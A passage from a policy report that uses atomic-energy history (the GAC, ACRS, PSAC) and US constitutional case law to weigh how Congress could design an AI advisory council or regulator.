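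Truman gave the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense, who reported to him on 31 January 1950. By Lilienthal's account, the meeting took about seven minutes. That day, in a letter in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) told the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, at a pace it would set jointly with the Defense Department. In the same letter he ordered simultaneous work on the bomb's other components and the means of delivering it, as Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when he was acting secretary of defense. In his public statement, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, Truman announced that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons." In March he approved a programme of the highest urgency.

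### What happened to the advisers

The members did not resign, and the committee went on advising the AEC. In 1951, after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much more promising design, the GAC supported developing it. Because terms were staggered, four of the nine members from 1949 had gone by 1952, and their successors included Willard Libby, a chemist who favoured the bomb. Oppenheimer left when his term ended that summer, and Rabi took over as chairman. Seaborg became chairman of the AEC itself in 1961.

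Oppenheimer was still a consultant to the AEC when the commission, by then chaired by Strauss, suspended his security clearance in December 1953. The charges covered his past links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing the following spring, the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned him closely about the 1949 report. Excerpts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* show Oppenheimer explaining that he and his colleagues had never meant their opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb then read him the sentence about never producing a super bomb, and Oppenheimer had to admit that the annex opposed the whole programme, not merely a crash effort.

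Rabi testified that the hearing was unnecessary because the AEC could simply have stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The commissioners voted four to one to deny the clearance, with Smyth dissenting, one day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract would have expired anyway. The majority relied on his character and associations and declared that it had given no weight to his opinions on the bomb, which is hard to reconcile with the hours Robb spent on them. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, citing a flawed process.

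### Technical advice and political judgment

The GAC gave the weapon a better than even chance of working, and this technical forecast was good. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, three years after the report, and the explosion was several hundred times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. Nobody in the government seriously disputed the forecast at the time, and all five commissioners accepted it, whether they were for or against the weapon.

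But the forecast did not support the recommendation. If anything, it helped the bomb's supporters, because a weapon that would probably work was one the Soviet Union could probably build too. The case against the Super rested on a moral judgment and on predictions about Soviet behaviour, and physicists had no special authority on either. Under the 1946 act, the GAC was to advise on "scientific and technical matters," so the Joint Chiefs had a point about jurisdiction. But the AEC had asked the committee about the common defence and security, which was more than a technical question. If members had given only a probability, they would have left out what they considered the most important part of their answer.

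It is still open to argument whether the GAC was right about the policy. Herbert York, who had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory that Teller helped to found, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically correct. He argued that large atomic bombs would have kept the United States safe even if it had started on the hydrogen bomb later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapon, thought that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead. The Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, only six years after the GAC's majority doubted that it would have one within ten. Sakharov's account weakens the majority's hope of setting an example, but it does less damage to York's argument, which doesn't depend on Soviet restraint.

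Two features of the process weakened the advice. No committed supporter of the Super took part in the drafting, so the committee did not have to answer the strongest case against its report. Almost all of the text also stayed secret until 1974. The committee had asked for a public statement explaining the weapon's effects, but Truman announced his decision without one and did not have to answer the committee's arguments in public.

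An AI committee would face the same mixture of technical and policy judgments if a president asked it whether to halt work on the most advanced models, as Senator Slotkin wants. Its members could test what a model can do, but not how China would respond to a halt or how much risk the country should accept. It would help if they kept the two kinds of judgment in separate documents, as the GAC partly did with its annexes, so that a president who rejected their policy advice could still use their measurements.

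### Advisers who served at the president's pleasure

Unlike the GAC, the President's Science Advisory Committee had direct access to the president. Dwight Eisenhower set it up in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, by moving an obscure panel of scientists into the White House. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became its chairman and Eisenhower's full-time science adviser. No law required the committee to exist. Eisenhower wanted independent advice on missiles and nuclear testing because he distrusted what the armed services told him. The committee's work helped persuade him to open technical talks with the Soviet Union in 1958 on detecting nuclear tests.

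That arrangement worked as long as presidents wanted it to. Several members opposed President Richard Nixon's plans for a missile defence system. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, had led a White House review of a proposed supersonic airliner, and in 1970 he testified against the plane in Congress while Nixon was still seeking money for it. Nixon's aides considered this disloyal. After his re-election, Nixon accepted the members' resignations, and in January 1973 he announced that he was abolishing the science adviser's office.

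Truman could ignore the GAC's report and wait for its members' terms to expire, but only Congress could abolish the committee. This made the GAC more secure but also more distant from the president, since its advice reached him through the AEC. A president who creates an AI committee by executive order would probably listen to it more than to one imposed by Congress, but the next president could revoke the order and close the committee.

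### A place in the licensing process

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has lasted much longer than either, mainly because of the job Congress gave it. This was the panel whose suppressed letter about a reactor near Detroit had infuriated Senator Clinton Anderson in 1956. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it a statutory body and required it to review reactor licence applications. The committee cannot refuse a licence, but the mandatory review meant that applicants had to answer its questions and the regulator had to address its report in public.

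The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes the committee as independent of the agency's staff and reporting directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. Most of its meetings are open, and anyone can ask to speak.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, told the NRC to reduce the functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law required and to confine its reviews to issues that were "unique, novel, and noteworthy." The committee applied that test in a 2026 letter on a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, looking only at aspects of five topics that met it. On 12 November the NRC announced a rule that makes the narrower role part of its regulations, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role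 to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments.

The order could go no further because of the 1957 law, which Congress is now considering changing. In July 2026, Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, H.R. 9613. Her case is reasonable. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from her office, points out that the government had few reactor experts of its own in 1957, whereas the committee now examines nearly every application on top of the NRC's own review. Many of those applications raise no new issues.

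The original text of Harshbarger's *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) went well beyond cutting routine work. It would have let the committee review an application only if the commissioners specifically requested it. Members could suggest a subject but could not take it up without permission. Kathy Castor of Florida, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, refused to support a bill that would "silence" the committee, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York named two problems that committee members had found on their own initiative, a cooling weakness in NuScale's small reactor and corrosion in one designed by Kairos Power. Democrats also worried that a president could keep an awkward review from starting by threatening to fire the commissioners, who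 would have to request it. The Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that a president may remove the heads of independent agencies.

Castor seems to have prevailed. The full committee approved the bill unanimously on 2 September, as Nuclear News reported in *U.S. House discusses new nuclear reactors, permitting reform bills* (2026), and the House passed it in November. The bill summary in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* no longer mentions a required request. It describes new flexibility for the ACRS to decline reviews that do not merit its attention, and a focus on reactor design and new or noteworthy safety issues. After the House vote, the bill would expire unless the Senate approved it before this Congress ends in early January.

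The main obstacle to copying this committee for AI is that the federal government does not license models, so there are no applications to review and no decisions that have to wait for a report. If Congress adopted something like the approval system in the Sanders-Casar bill, expert review could be a required part of it. Until then, an AI advisory committee would be closer to the GAC, and officials could ignore its advice.

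### The AI committee that already exists

Congress has already created an expert committee on AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of a defence bill at the start of 2021, required the commerce secretary to set up a National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president and the White House office that coordinates federal AI research. The secretary appoints the members after consulting other officials. Gina Raimondo, then the secretary, named the first 27 in April 2022. They came from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society. Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI, chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was her deputy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also a member.

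The committee held public meetings and published its first report in May 2023, with recommendations on trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. Shorter papers followed, some from a subcommittee on police use of AI. Several of the committee's ideas were sensible, such as more support for NIST's standards work, but there is little evidence that it changed any decision about a frontier model.

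Critics of the committee usually say that its remit was too broad for deep work, and the text of the law supports this criticism. It lists about a dozen subjects, from American competitiveness and the balance of research spending to legal rights and opportunities for different regions. The GAC advised one agency on one technology, and in October 1949 it spent two days on essentially one weapon. The AI committee had three times as many members, most with demanding jobs elsewhere, and had to cover nearly everything that AI might affect. The law also did not give it access to unreleased models. Clark presumably knew a lot about Anthropic's, but he could not share that knowledge with a colleague from Google at a public meeting.

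The committee still exists in law because Congress exempted it from the rule that most advisory committees expire after two years unless renewed. But a commerce secretary who has no use for its advice can leave seats empty and call few meetings. It has had little part in the 2026 debate, in which Slotkin, Van Hollen and the others have proposed new bodies rather than a stronger version of this one.

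The executive branch can quickly end a committee that has no statute behind it. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees.

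### Open meetings, balance and money

Any new panel of this kind would have to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most groups of outsiders that advise the president or an agency. The act requires a written charter and public notice of meetings. Meetings are normally open, and a federal official has to approve the agenda and attend. The agency can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, but it has to explain why. The act does not cover committees of Congress, so it did not apply to Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums in 2023.

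These rules suit a committee that discusses general policy. A committee that examined an unreleased model would spend most of its time on the developer's secrets and on weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Nearly all of its useful sessions would therefore be closed, and the public would learn little more than their dates. The GAC also met in closed sessions, but gave no public notice of them.

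Membership must also be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented. The act doesn't define balance, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce it. It is unclear which views on AI would need balancing. A committee could have equal numbers from industry and universities and still contain nobody who thinks that development should stop, or nobody who considers the dangers exaggerated. The GAC of 1949 would have had trouble meeting this requirement, since support for pursuing the hydrogen bomb, the position the government adopted, was missing from the committee.

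Separate laws govern conflicts of interest. Experts on an advisory committee usually count as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. A criminal statute bars them from taking part in a "particular matter" that would affect their finances or their employer's. The term covers decisions about a named company or a small, identifiable group of companies. An ethics rule allows committee members to work on some matters that affect their employer only as one of a group, but that exception does not cover members who own shares. Companies can also send representatives, who speak openly for an industry and are exempt from these laws because they are not government employees.

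The conflict-of-interest rules are most restrictive where expert advice would be most valuable. A committee can write about the future of work for years without considering a particular matter that would trigger them. But if it assessed OpenAI's newest model, members who work for OpenAI or have large holdings in it would have to recuse themselves. An engineer from Anthropic would be in a similar position, because a finding against a rival could make Anthropic more valuable. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for one of a handful of developers, and many of them hold shares. University researchers know less about the newest systems, and some depend on the developers for money or computing power.

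The GAC could avoid financial conflicts of interest more easily because the government owned the plants and the plutonium. Buckley's employer had a contract with the AEC, but nobody on the committee could have made a fortune from a decision on the hydrogen bomb. A member of an AI committee who owned shares in a developer could gain or lose millions from a single recommendation.

### Ways around the conflict

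The strictest remedy is to appoint only people with no financial stake. The Food and Drug Administration's experience offers some evidence that this makes panels harder to fill. Its advisory panels evaluate new drugs, and many of the best specialists have done paid work for drug companies. An agency can waive the conflict rule for an adviser whose expertise it needs badly enough, but in 2007 Congress put a declining cap on the FDA's waivers. Congress removed the cap in 2012, after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill its panels. Far fewer people have worked on the largest AI models than the thousands of medical specialists available at universities and hospitals.

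Waivers with full public disclosure would keep those people available. Readers of a report could then see who owned what and discount the findings accordingly, but they might dismiss them entirely. A finding that a model was safe would persuade few sceptics if half its signatories held shares in AI companies.

A better arrangement may be to treat the developers' engineers as witnesses. They would explain their systems and answer questions, and members without a stake would deliberate and write the report alone. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, work roughly this way. However, a company would decide what information its witnesses bring. Members who have never trained such a system may not know which question would expose a problem, and a committee that can only advise cannot force an answer.

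Former employees of AI developers would know what to ask. A committee could require them to sell their shares and wait a year or so before joining, which would also reduce suspicion that they were favouring old colleagues. But AI changes so quickly that someone who left a developer in late 2025 would have missed several generations of models by now.

The government could also hire experts full time and forbid outside work, as the 1946 act did for the AEC's commissioners. They would have no divided loyalties while they served, and they could spend months on one system instead of a few days each quarter. But they would be hard to keep. According to Daily Energy Insider, Representative Robert Menendez told the House energy subcommittee in July that even the NRC, an established agency in a much less lucrative field, had lost more than 400 career staff since January 2025. He wanted to raise its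 senior managers' pay ceiling by 10 per cent. An AI developer can offer a leading researcher many times a federal salary, so a full-time committee would probably have to rely on people who were already wealthy or cared little about money.

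## One council with members from both branches

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) had to fight the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for information, and the General Advisory Committee could reach the president only through the AEC. A council of senators and executive officials might avoid both problems. The officials would know what their agencies were doing, and the senators could turn the council's findings into bills. The Constitution permits such a body, and Congress has created several. But these bodies can do little more than investigate, report and recommend, because the courts have repeatedly stopped members of Congress and their agents from sharing in executive power.

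### The nearest AI proposal

None of the 2026 plans for a standing AI council reserves seats for both branches. Neither does the regulator that Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein outlined in September in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He suggests about five members, who might have to consult the secretaries of state and defense on some questions.

The closest proposal is for a temporary commission on AI's economic effects. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act* (2026) on 11 March. It would create a 14-member commission. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would choose three members each, and the two minority leaders would choose two each. Each leader would have to pick one serving member of their own chamber, for a total of four legislators. The other six appointees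 would be outside experts on AI, education, retraining or tax. The deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the treasury would be nonvoting members.

The commission could issue subpoenas only with the signatures of both co-chairs, who would come from different parties and different chambers, so neither party could summon a company alone. Agencies would have to give it "full and current briefings," which is close to what the AEC had to give the JCAE. It would publish an interim report within seven months of the bill becoming law and a final report within 13 months, then close 120 days after the final report. The bill provides $5.25 million and exempts the commission from the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Freedom of Information Act, so the public could not insist on attending its meetings or reading its papers.

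Warner announced the plan just after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told agencies to cut ties with it (Rundle 2026, *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*). But the bill is mostly about jobs, schools, taxes and industry. The Defense Department gets no seat, and the commission would have no particular duty to look at the dangers of frontier models.

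### What the courts allow

The Incompatibility Clause in Article I of the Constitution bars anyone holding "any Office under the United States" from being a member of either chamber of Congress. A senator therefore cannot also be secretary of defense, or take a council seat that amounts to a federal office. The Supreme Court has never decided how far the clause reaches. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), a group of anti-war reservists sued to stop members of Congress from holding commissions in the military reserves, as about 130 did at the time. The Court threw out the case because the reservists had suffered no injury of their own.

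Under *Buckley v. Valeo*, decided in January 1976, whether a seat is an office depends mainly on what its holder can do. Congress had created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to enforce the campaign finance laws. The president chose two of its six voting members and congressional leaders chose the other four. The Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer of the United States. Only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint such officers. Because congressional leaders had chosen some of its members, the FEC could not write rules, bring lawsuits or decide who was eligible for public campaign money. It could still collect and publish information, because Congress could have given that job to one of its own committees. That May, Congress rebuilt the commission with six presidential appointees.

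*INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the legislative veto, another way for Congress to keep control. The JCAE had used it to control some of the AEC's decisions. Jagdish Chadha, a student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The law let either chamber reverse such a decision by itself, and the House did so in 1975. The Court ruled that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Since the House cannot overrule an official by its own vote, a council containing a few of its members cannot do so either.

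Congress then tried to rely on an official it could dismiss. A 1985 deficit-reduction law required the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, to calculate the spending cuts that the president had to make. The president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove one before the term ends. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court held that Congress could not give the job of carrying out a law to someone it could fire. Congress had never removed a comptroller general, but the Court thought the threat of removal was enough.

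The 1991 case about Washington's airports is the closest parallel to a proposed AI council. Congress had leased National and Dulles airports to a regional authority on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto its main decisions, including its budget. The law said that these nine served "in their individual capacities" as representatives of air travellers, but the Court treated them as agents of Congress. It held that they could not use the veto if it was an executive power, and that if it was a legislative power, Congress had to exercise it by passing a law.

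Congress tried again with a weaker board. The airports authority would choose its members from lists that congressional leaders drew up. The board could recommend changes and delay a decision while Congress considered it, but could no longer veto anything. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down that version too, in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). A council that could do no more than delay a model's release for 60 days would face the same objection.

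The same appeals court had gone further in 1993. The rebuilt FEC still included two employees of Congress, the secretary of the Senate and the clerk of the House, as members without votes. When the commission sued the National Rifle Association's political fund over illegal contributions, the fund argued that the commission itself was unlawful. The judges agreed, holding that the "mere presence" of agents of Congress on a body with executive powers broke the separation of powers, since even non-voting members can influence their colleagues. The Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 1994 because the FEC had no authority to appeal on its own. The ruling therefore binds only the courts in Washington, but companies would most likely sue there.

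Giving legislators a minority of the seats, or no votes, does not make a mixed council lawful once it has an executive power. A council that is lawful as an investigator can become unlawful if Congress later gives it even one such power.

### Who can fire the regulator

Congress could instead leave its own members off the council and limit the president's power to fire those who serve on it. It did this with many regulatory commissions, whose members a president could fire only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ruled out this option in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

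President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could fire them, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected them. The Court held that the commission exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will.

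The ruling does not cover every federal body. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history. The Court also recognised in *Slaughter*, citing *Buckley*, that some offices carry no executive power. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the members of a council that only investigates and advises. A regulator that could fine OpenAI would almost certainly not qualify for that exception, and an agency created in 2027 could hardly rely on the Federal Reserve's history. Sunstein considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make an AI regulator independent. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to fire its members without cause, but admits that nobody could enforce this.

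The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some tools that Congress still has. Congress could require a minimum number of members before an agency acts, or enough votes that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. These rules make it harder for an agency to act, which may be the wrong kind of restraint for AI. If companies could release models unless the regulator objected, a president could prevent every objection by firing enough members to leave the regulator without a quorum. A quorum rule would protect the public only if the law banned releases without approval.

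Congress also could not easily take back a power that a president was misusing, because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out, the president would probably veto any attempt. Senators who watched the Pentagon blacklist one AI developer in March have reason to consider this before they give any president the power to stop a model.

### Bodies that have mixed the branches

Congress has nonetheless put legislators and officials on the same body several times, usually by giving it no executive power.

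| Body | Seats | Members of Congress | Executive officials | Outside members | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Commission | 21 (at first 15) | 18 (at first 12) | 3 | None | Since 1976 |
| Congressional-Executive Commission on China | 23 | 18 | 5 | None | Since 2000 |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | 14 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2019–2021 |
| National Security Commission on AI | 15 | None | None | 15 | 2019–2021 |
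| Warner-Rounds commission (proposed) | 14 | 4 | 4, without votes | 6 | About 17 months |

The Helsinki Commission, formally the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, is the best evidence that a standing body with members from both branches can last. It monitors compliance with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries made promises about borders, trade and human rights. Representative Millicent Fenwick and Senator Clifford Case, both New Jersey Republicans, led the campaign to create it. Fenwick had seen firsthand what Soviet emigration policy did to families, according to Lentz's account of the commission's origins on its website.

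President Gerald Ford's advisers disliked the bill. The budget office called the proposed commission a hybrid that would duplicate existing work, and warned that it would have money, staff, subpoena power and no end date, all outside the president's effective control. But the Justice Department saw no constitutional problem. In a letter included in the White House's *S. 2679* (1976), it cited *Buckley*, decided four months earlier. It reasoned that the commission's members would not be officers of the United States because the commission would only collect information and pass it to Congress. Congress overwhelmingly supported the bill, and Ford signed it on 3 June 1976.

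The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe originally had six senators, six representatives and one official each from the State, Defense and Commerce departments. Congress later raised each chamber's share to nine, five from the majority party and four from the minority, according to the commission's *Public Law Establishing the Commission*. The Speaker and the president of the Senate appoint these members, and the US president appoints the other three. The chair alternates between the chambers with each Congress. A four-person panel, including the senior minority member from each chamber, controls most staff hiring, which makes it hard for a chair to fill the office with allies. The staff count as employees of Congress.

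Like the JCAE, the CSCE Commission could split evenly under a divided Congress. Its three executive-branch officials would then hold the deciding votes if they were allowed to vote. Ford made sure early on that his officials would not be full members, mainly because of the president's control of diplomacy. Scowcroft recorded in *Follow-on Letter to Chairman Dante Fascell of the CSCE Commission* that Fascell, a Florida Democrat, had accepted observer status for them.

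Fascell's reply weakens one of the main arguments for a mixed council. He told Ford that the commission would keep requesting documents from department heads rather than through the officials who had been representing those departments at its meetings. So even with three executive officials attending, the commission got its information much as an ordinary committee would. The law also required the president to send the commission a report every six months, until Congress repealed that requirement in 2021.

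The Helsinki Commission can subpoena witnesses and documents, hold hearings and report to Congress. According to the commission, its members and staff also take part in US delegations to the organisation that grew out of the 1975 conference. It cannot send a bill to the floor, but its members can introduce bills in their own chambers. Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland, a former chair of the commission, was the main Senate sponsor of the Magnitsky Act of 2012, which punished Russian officials for human rights abuses. Having members who can introduce bills may be the most realistic way for an AI council with no decision-making power to influence the law.

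The executive branch never became comfortable with such bodies. In 1989 William Barr, who then headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent government lawyers a memo on ten common ways Congress weakened the presidency. The memo, *Common Legislative Encroachments On Executive Branch Authority*, included hybrid commissions. An administration that agrees with Barr can leave its seats empty or send junior people. According to the Helsinki Commission's *Commissioners*, its executive seats in 2020 usually went to assistant secretaries, who are senior officials but rank several steps below the president.

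### Two commissions that reported and closed

In the defence law of 2018, Congress created two temporary commissions that bear on AI. One of them, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, was to compare strategies for defending the country against cyberattacks. Its name and method were modelled on an exercise that President Eisenhower ordered in 1953. Three teams, one led by George Kennan, each had to develop a different strategy towards the Soviet Union and argue for it in front of Eisenhower.

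It had 14 seats, with the same split among legislators, officials and outsiders as in the Warner-Rounds bill. The four party leaders in Congress chose ten members, including four legislators. The officials were the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security, the second-ranking intelligence official and the director of the FBI. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, co-chaired it.

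The commission could hold hearings, demand information and make recommendations, but it could not give orders to agencies or companies. Its March 2020 report made about 80 recommendations, and Congress put roughly 25 of them into the next annual defence law. One of these created the post of national cyber director, which Chris Inglis, a member of the commission, was the first to hold. The commission closed at the end of 2021, and a private think tank took over tracking its recommendations.

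The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had 15 members, none of them serving legislators or executive officials. The chair and the senior minority member of six congressional committees each appointed one member, the defense secretary appointed two and the commerce secretary appointed one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. Other members worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all had a large commercial interest in what the government decided to buy.

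The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence still had help from the executive branch. In its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, it thanked departments for lending it civilian and military staff and for giving it many briefings, some of them classified. A body can learn a great deal from agencies without giving them a seat, if they want to cooperate. The report's recommendations included a large increase in research spending and a permanent technology council in the White House under the vice-president. Several of the recommendations became law, but the one for the council did not. The commission closed in October 2021.

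It also lost a lawsuit over secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that Marc Rotenberg then led, sued for the commission's records in 2019. A federal judge ruled that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act and, in 2020, that it also had to follow the open-meetings rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The exemptions in the Warner-Rounds bill would prevent another such case, but they would also let a commission hide embarrassing information.

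King and Gallagher could write the Solarium Commission's ideas into bills themselves, while Schmidt's commission had to persuade the committees that had appointed its members. This seems to be a good reason to give legislators seats, although Schmidt's commission also got many proposals into the annual defence law, which passes every year whoever writes the amendments. Recommendations to restrict AI companies would need a bill of their own or be much harder to get into the defence law.

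### The case for a temporary body first

Zoë Baird's proposal of October 2026 relies on this tradition. Baird wants a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role before Congress writes a regulatory law. The members from Congress would be the leaders of its committees on technology, commerce and national security. AI developers would hold some but not all of the business seats. Baird does not say how many seats there would be or who would fill them. She also does not mention serving executive officials, so the commission would mix public and private members rather than members of the two branches.

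She would have the commission start with what the federal government should do about AI, what abilities it has or lacks, and what it could do in an emergency. The commission would then consider what companies that build or use AI systems should be responsible for, and how the government should audit them and enforce the rules. It would also consider how developers, agencies and allied governments should share information about risks before they cause harm. Finally, it would decide which international alliances are most urgent, including agreements with China. She wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review right away, without waiting for the commission's answers.

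The best argument for this order comes from the case law, though Baird does not make it. Congress cannot decide who may sit on a permanent council until it knows what the council will do, because legislators can sit on a council that investigates but not on one that approves models. A temporary commission could work out the council's job first, and its mixed membership would be lawful because it would only advise. It would also threaten committee chairs less, since they would lose no bills to it and might sit on it themselves.

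Her historical examples are less helpful on speed. She cites the Aspin-Brown Commission, which Congress created to reconsider the CIA's purpose after the Cold War, and the 9/11 Commission. Aspin-Brown reported in 1996, more than six years after the Berlin Wall fell. Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, and its report came out 20 months later. The six-month plan came from a private task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when Baird ran the foundation. The task force did not have to wait for Congress to pass a law or for party leaders to agree on members.

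Those steps take time. The Warner-Rounds bill would allow 45 days to appoint members and 60 days before the first meeting. The National Security Commission on AI held its first full meeting about seven months after Trump signed the law that created it. Baird wants Congress to be ready to legislate by the spring of 2027. But even if the new Congress created her commission on its first day in January, a six-month deadline would fall in July.

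Six months is also a long time in AI, and Congress can use a pending report as an excuse to do nothing. The Center for American Progress, where Baird is a senior fellow, considers the joint select committee it proposes the best chance for action on automated AI research. A commission seems the better choice for designing a permanent regulator, where a mistake would be hard to undo, but it is a poor choice for dealing with the few dangers on which members of Congress already roughly agree.

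### Testing a 21-seat council

One possible council would have the original 15 seats of the Helsinki Commission plus six outside experts, as on the Solarium Commission. Six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, would hold 12 of the 21 seats. The president would appoint one official each from the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments, and party leaders in Congress would choose the six experts. Congress would have to create the council by law, because doing so would place duties on executive officials.

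**Publishing a report.** This council could test the developers' safety claims against public evidence and publish its conclusions. *Buckley* allowed the original FEC to gather and publish information, and the Justice Department accepted the Helsinki Commission for the same reason. A company might lose customers or fall in value by billions after a harsh report, but its legal rights would not change. The council would need rules on classified material and trade secrets, and the three officials might dissent from anything that criticised their departments.

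Suppose the council suspected that a developer had concealed a dangerous test result. If it had subpoena power by law, as the Helsinki Commission does, it could demand the documents in order to report to Congress or recommend legislation. It could not use a subpoena to build a case for fining the company, because law enforcement belongs to the executive branch. The council would also depend on the executive branch to enforce the subpoena. Under the contempt statutes that the Warner-Rounds bill adopts, refusing to comply is a crime, but federal prosecutors decide whether to bring the case, so a company on good terms with the administration might reasonably expect not to be prosecuted.

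If Congress gave the council $100 million for safety research, the council could not choose who received the grants, because *Buckley* barred the FEC's congressional appointees from deciding who is eligible for federal money. Congress has not always respected this limit. Two senators and two representatives sit among the 13 trustees of the Harry S. Truman Scholarship Foundation, which has awarded public money to students since the 1970s. No one seems to have thought a scholarship valuable enough to justify a constitutional lawsuit, but a company or laboratory that lost a multimillion-dollar AI grant might sue. The safe arrangement is for the council to recommend priorities and for an agency such as the National Science Foundation to make the awards.

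The council fails this test most clearly if it can block a model's release. Ordering a model kept off the market is an exercise of significant authority under *Buckley*, so neither the legislators nor the experts chosen by congressional leaders could take part in issuing the order. The airports case rules out a veto by members of Congress even if they claim to represent users or the public. If the order were called legislative instead, *Chadha* would require a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or a successful override. Under the 1993 FEC ruling, the legislators would have to leave the council even if they had no vote.

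Removing the members of Congress would leave nine seats, and the president or a department head, rather than the party leaders, would have to appoint the six experts. The council could then block a model if Congress gave it that authority by law. But it would be an executive regulator, and after *Slaughter* the president could fire any member who disagreed with him about whether to block a model.

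Congress could get closer to what it wants by creating two bodies. A regulator under the president would decide on releases, and the 21-seat council would watch the regulator. The law could require the regulator to send the council its safety findings when it made a decision and to answer the council's questions in public. The law should not make the regulator wait for the council's opinion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can be a mandatory part of licensing partly because no member of Congress sits on it. If the regulator had to wait for a council with 12 legislators, that council would look much like the second airports board.

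## What the council could demand and decide

The federal government has already interfered with the release of AI models, without any law written for the purpose. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies thought officials were overreacting to the safety problems they had found, and that other technology leaders complained that the process was ad hoc. A standing AI council could replace some of these ad hoc decisions with rules, but each power it might seek has its own legal requirements.

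| Power | What the body could do | Legal form it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish advice | Study models with the developers' consent and publish its opinion | An executive order or a resolution of Congress |
| Require answers | Make developers report tests and incidents | A law |
| Compel documents and testimony | Summon an executive or demand internal records | For a committee of Congress, a resolution; for any other body, a law |
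| Inspect | Test unreleased models and read the logs of what they did | A law, and usually a warrant if the company objects |
| Order a correction | Make a developer fix, restrict or withdraw a model | A law that sets a standard, with appeal to the courts |
| License or forbid | Keep a model off the market without official approval | A law, with executive officials making the decision |

### From advice to licences

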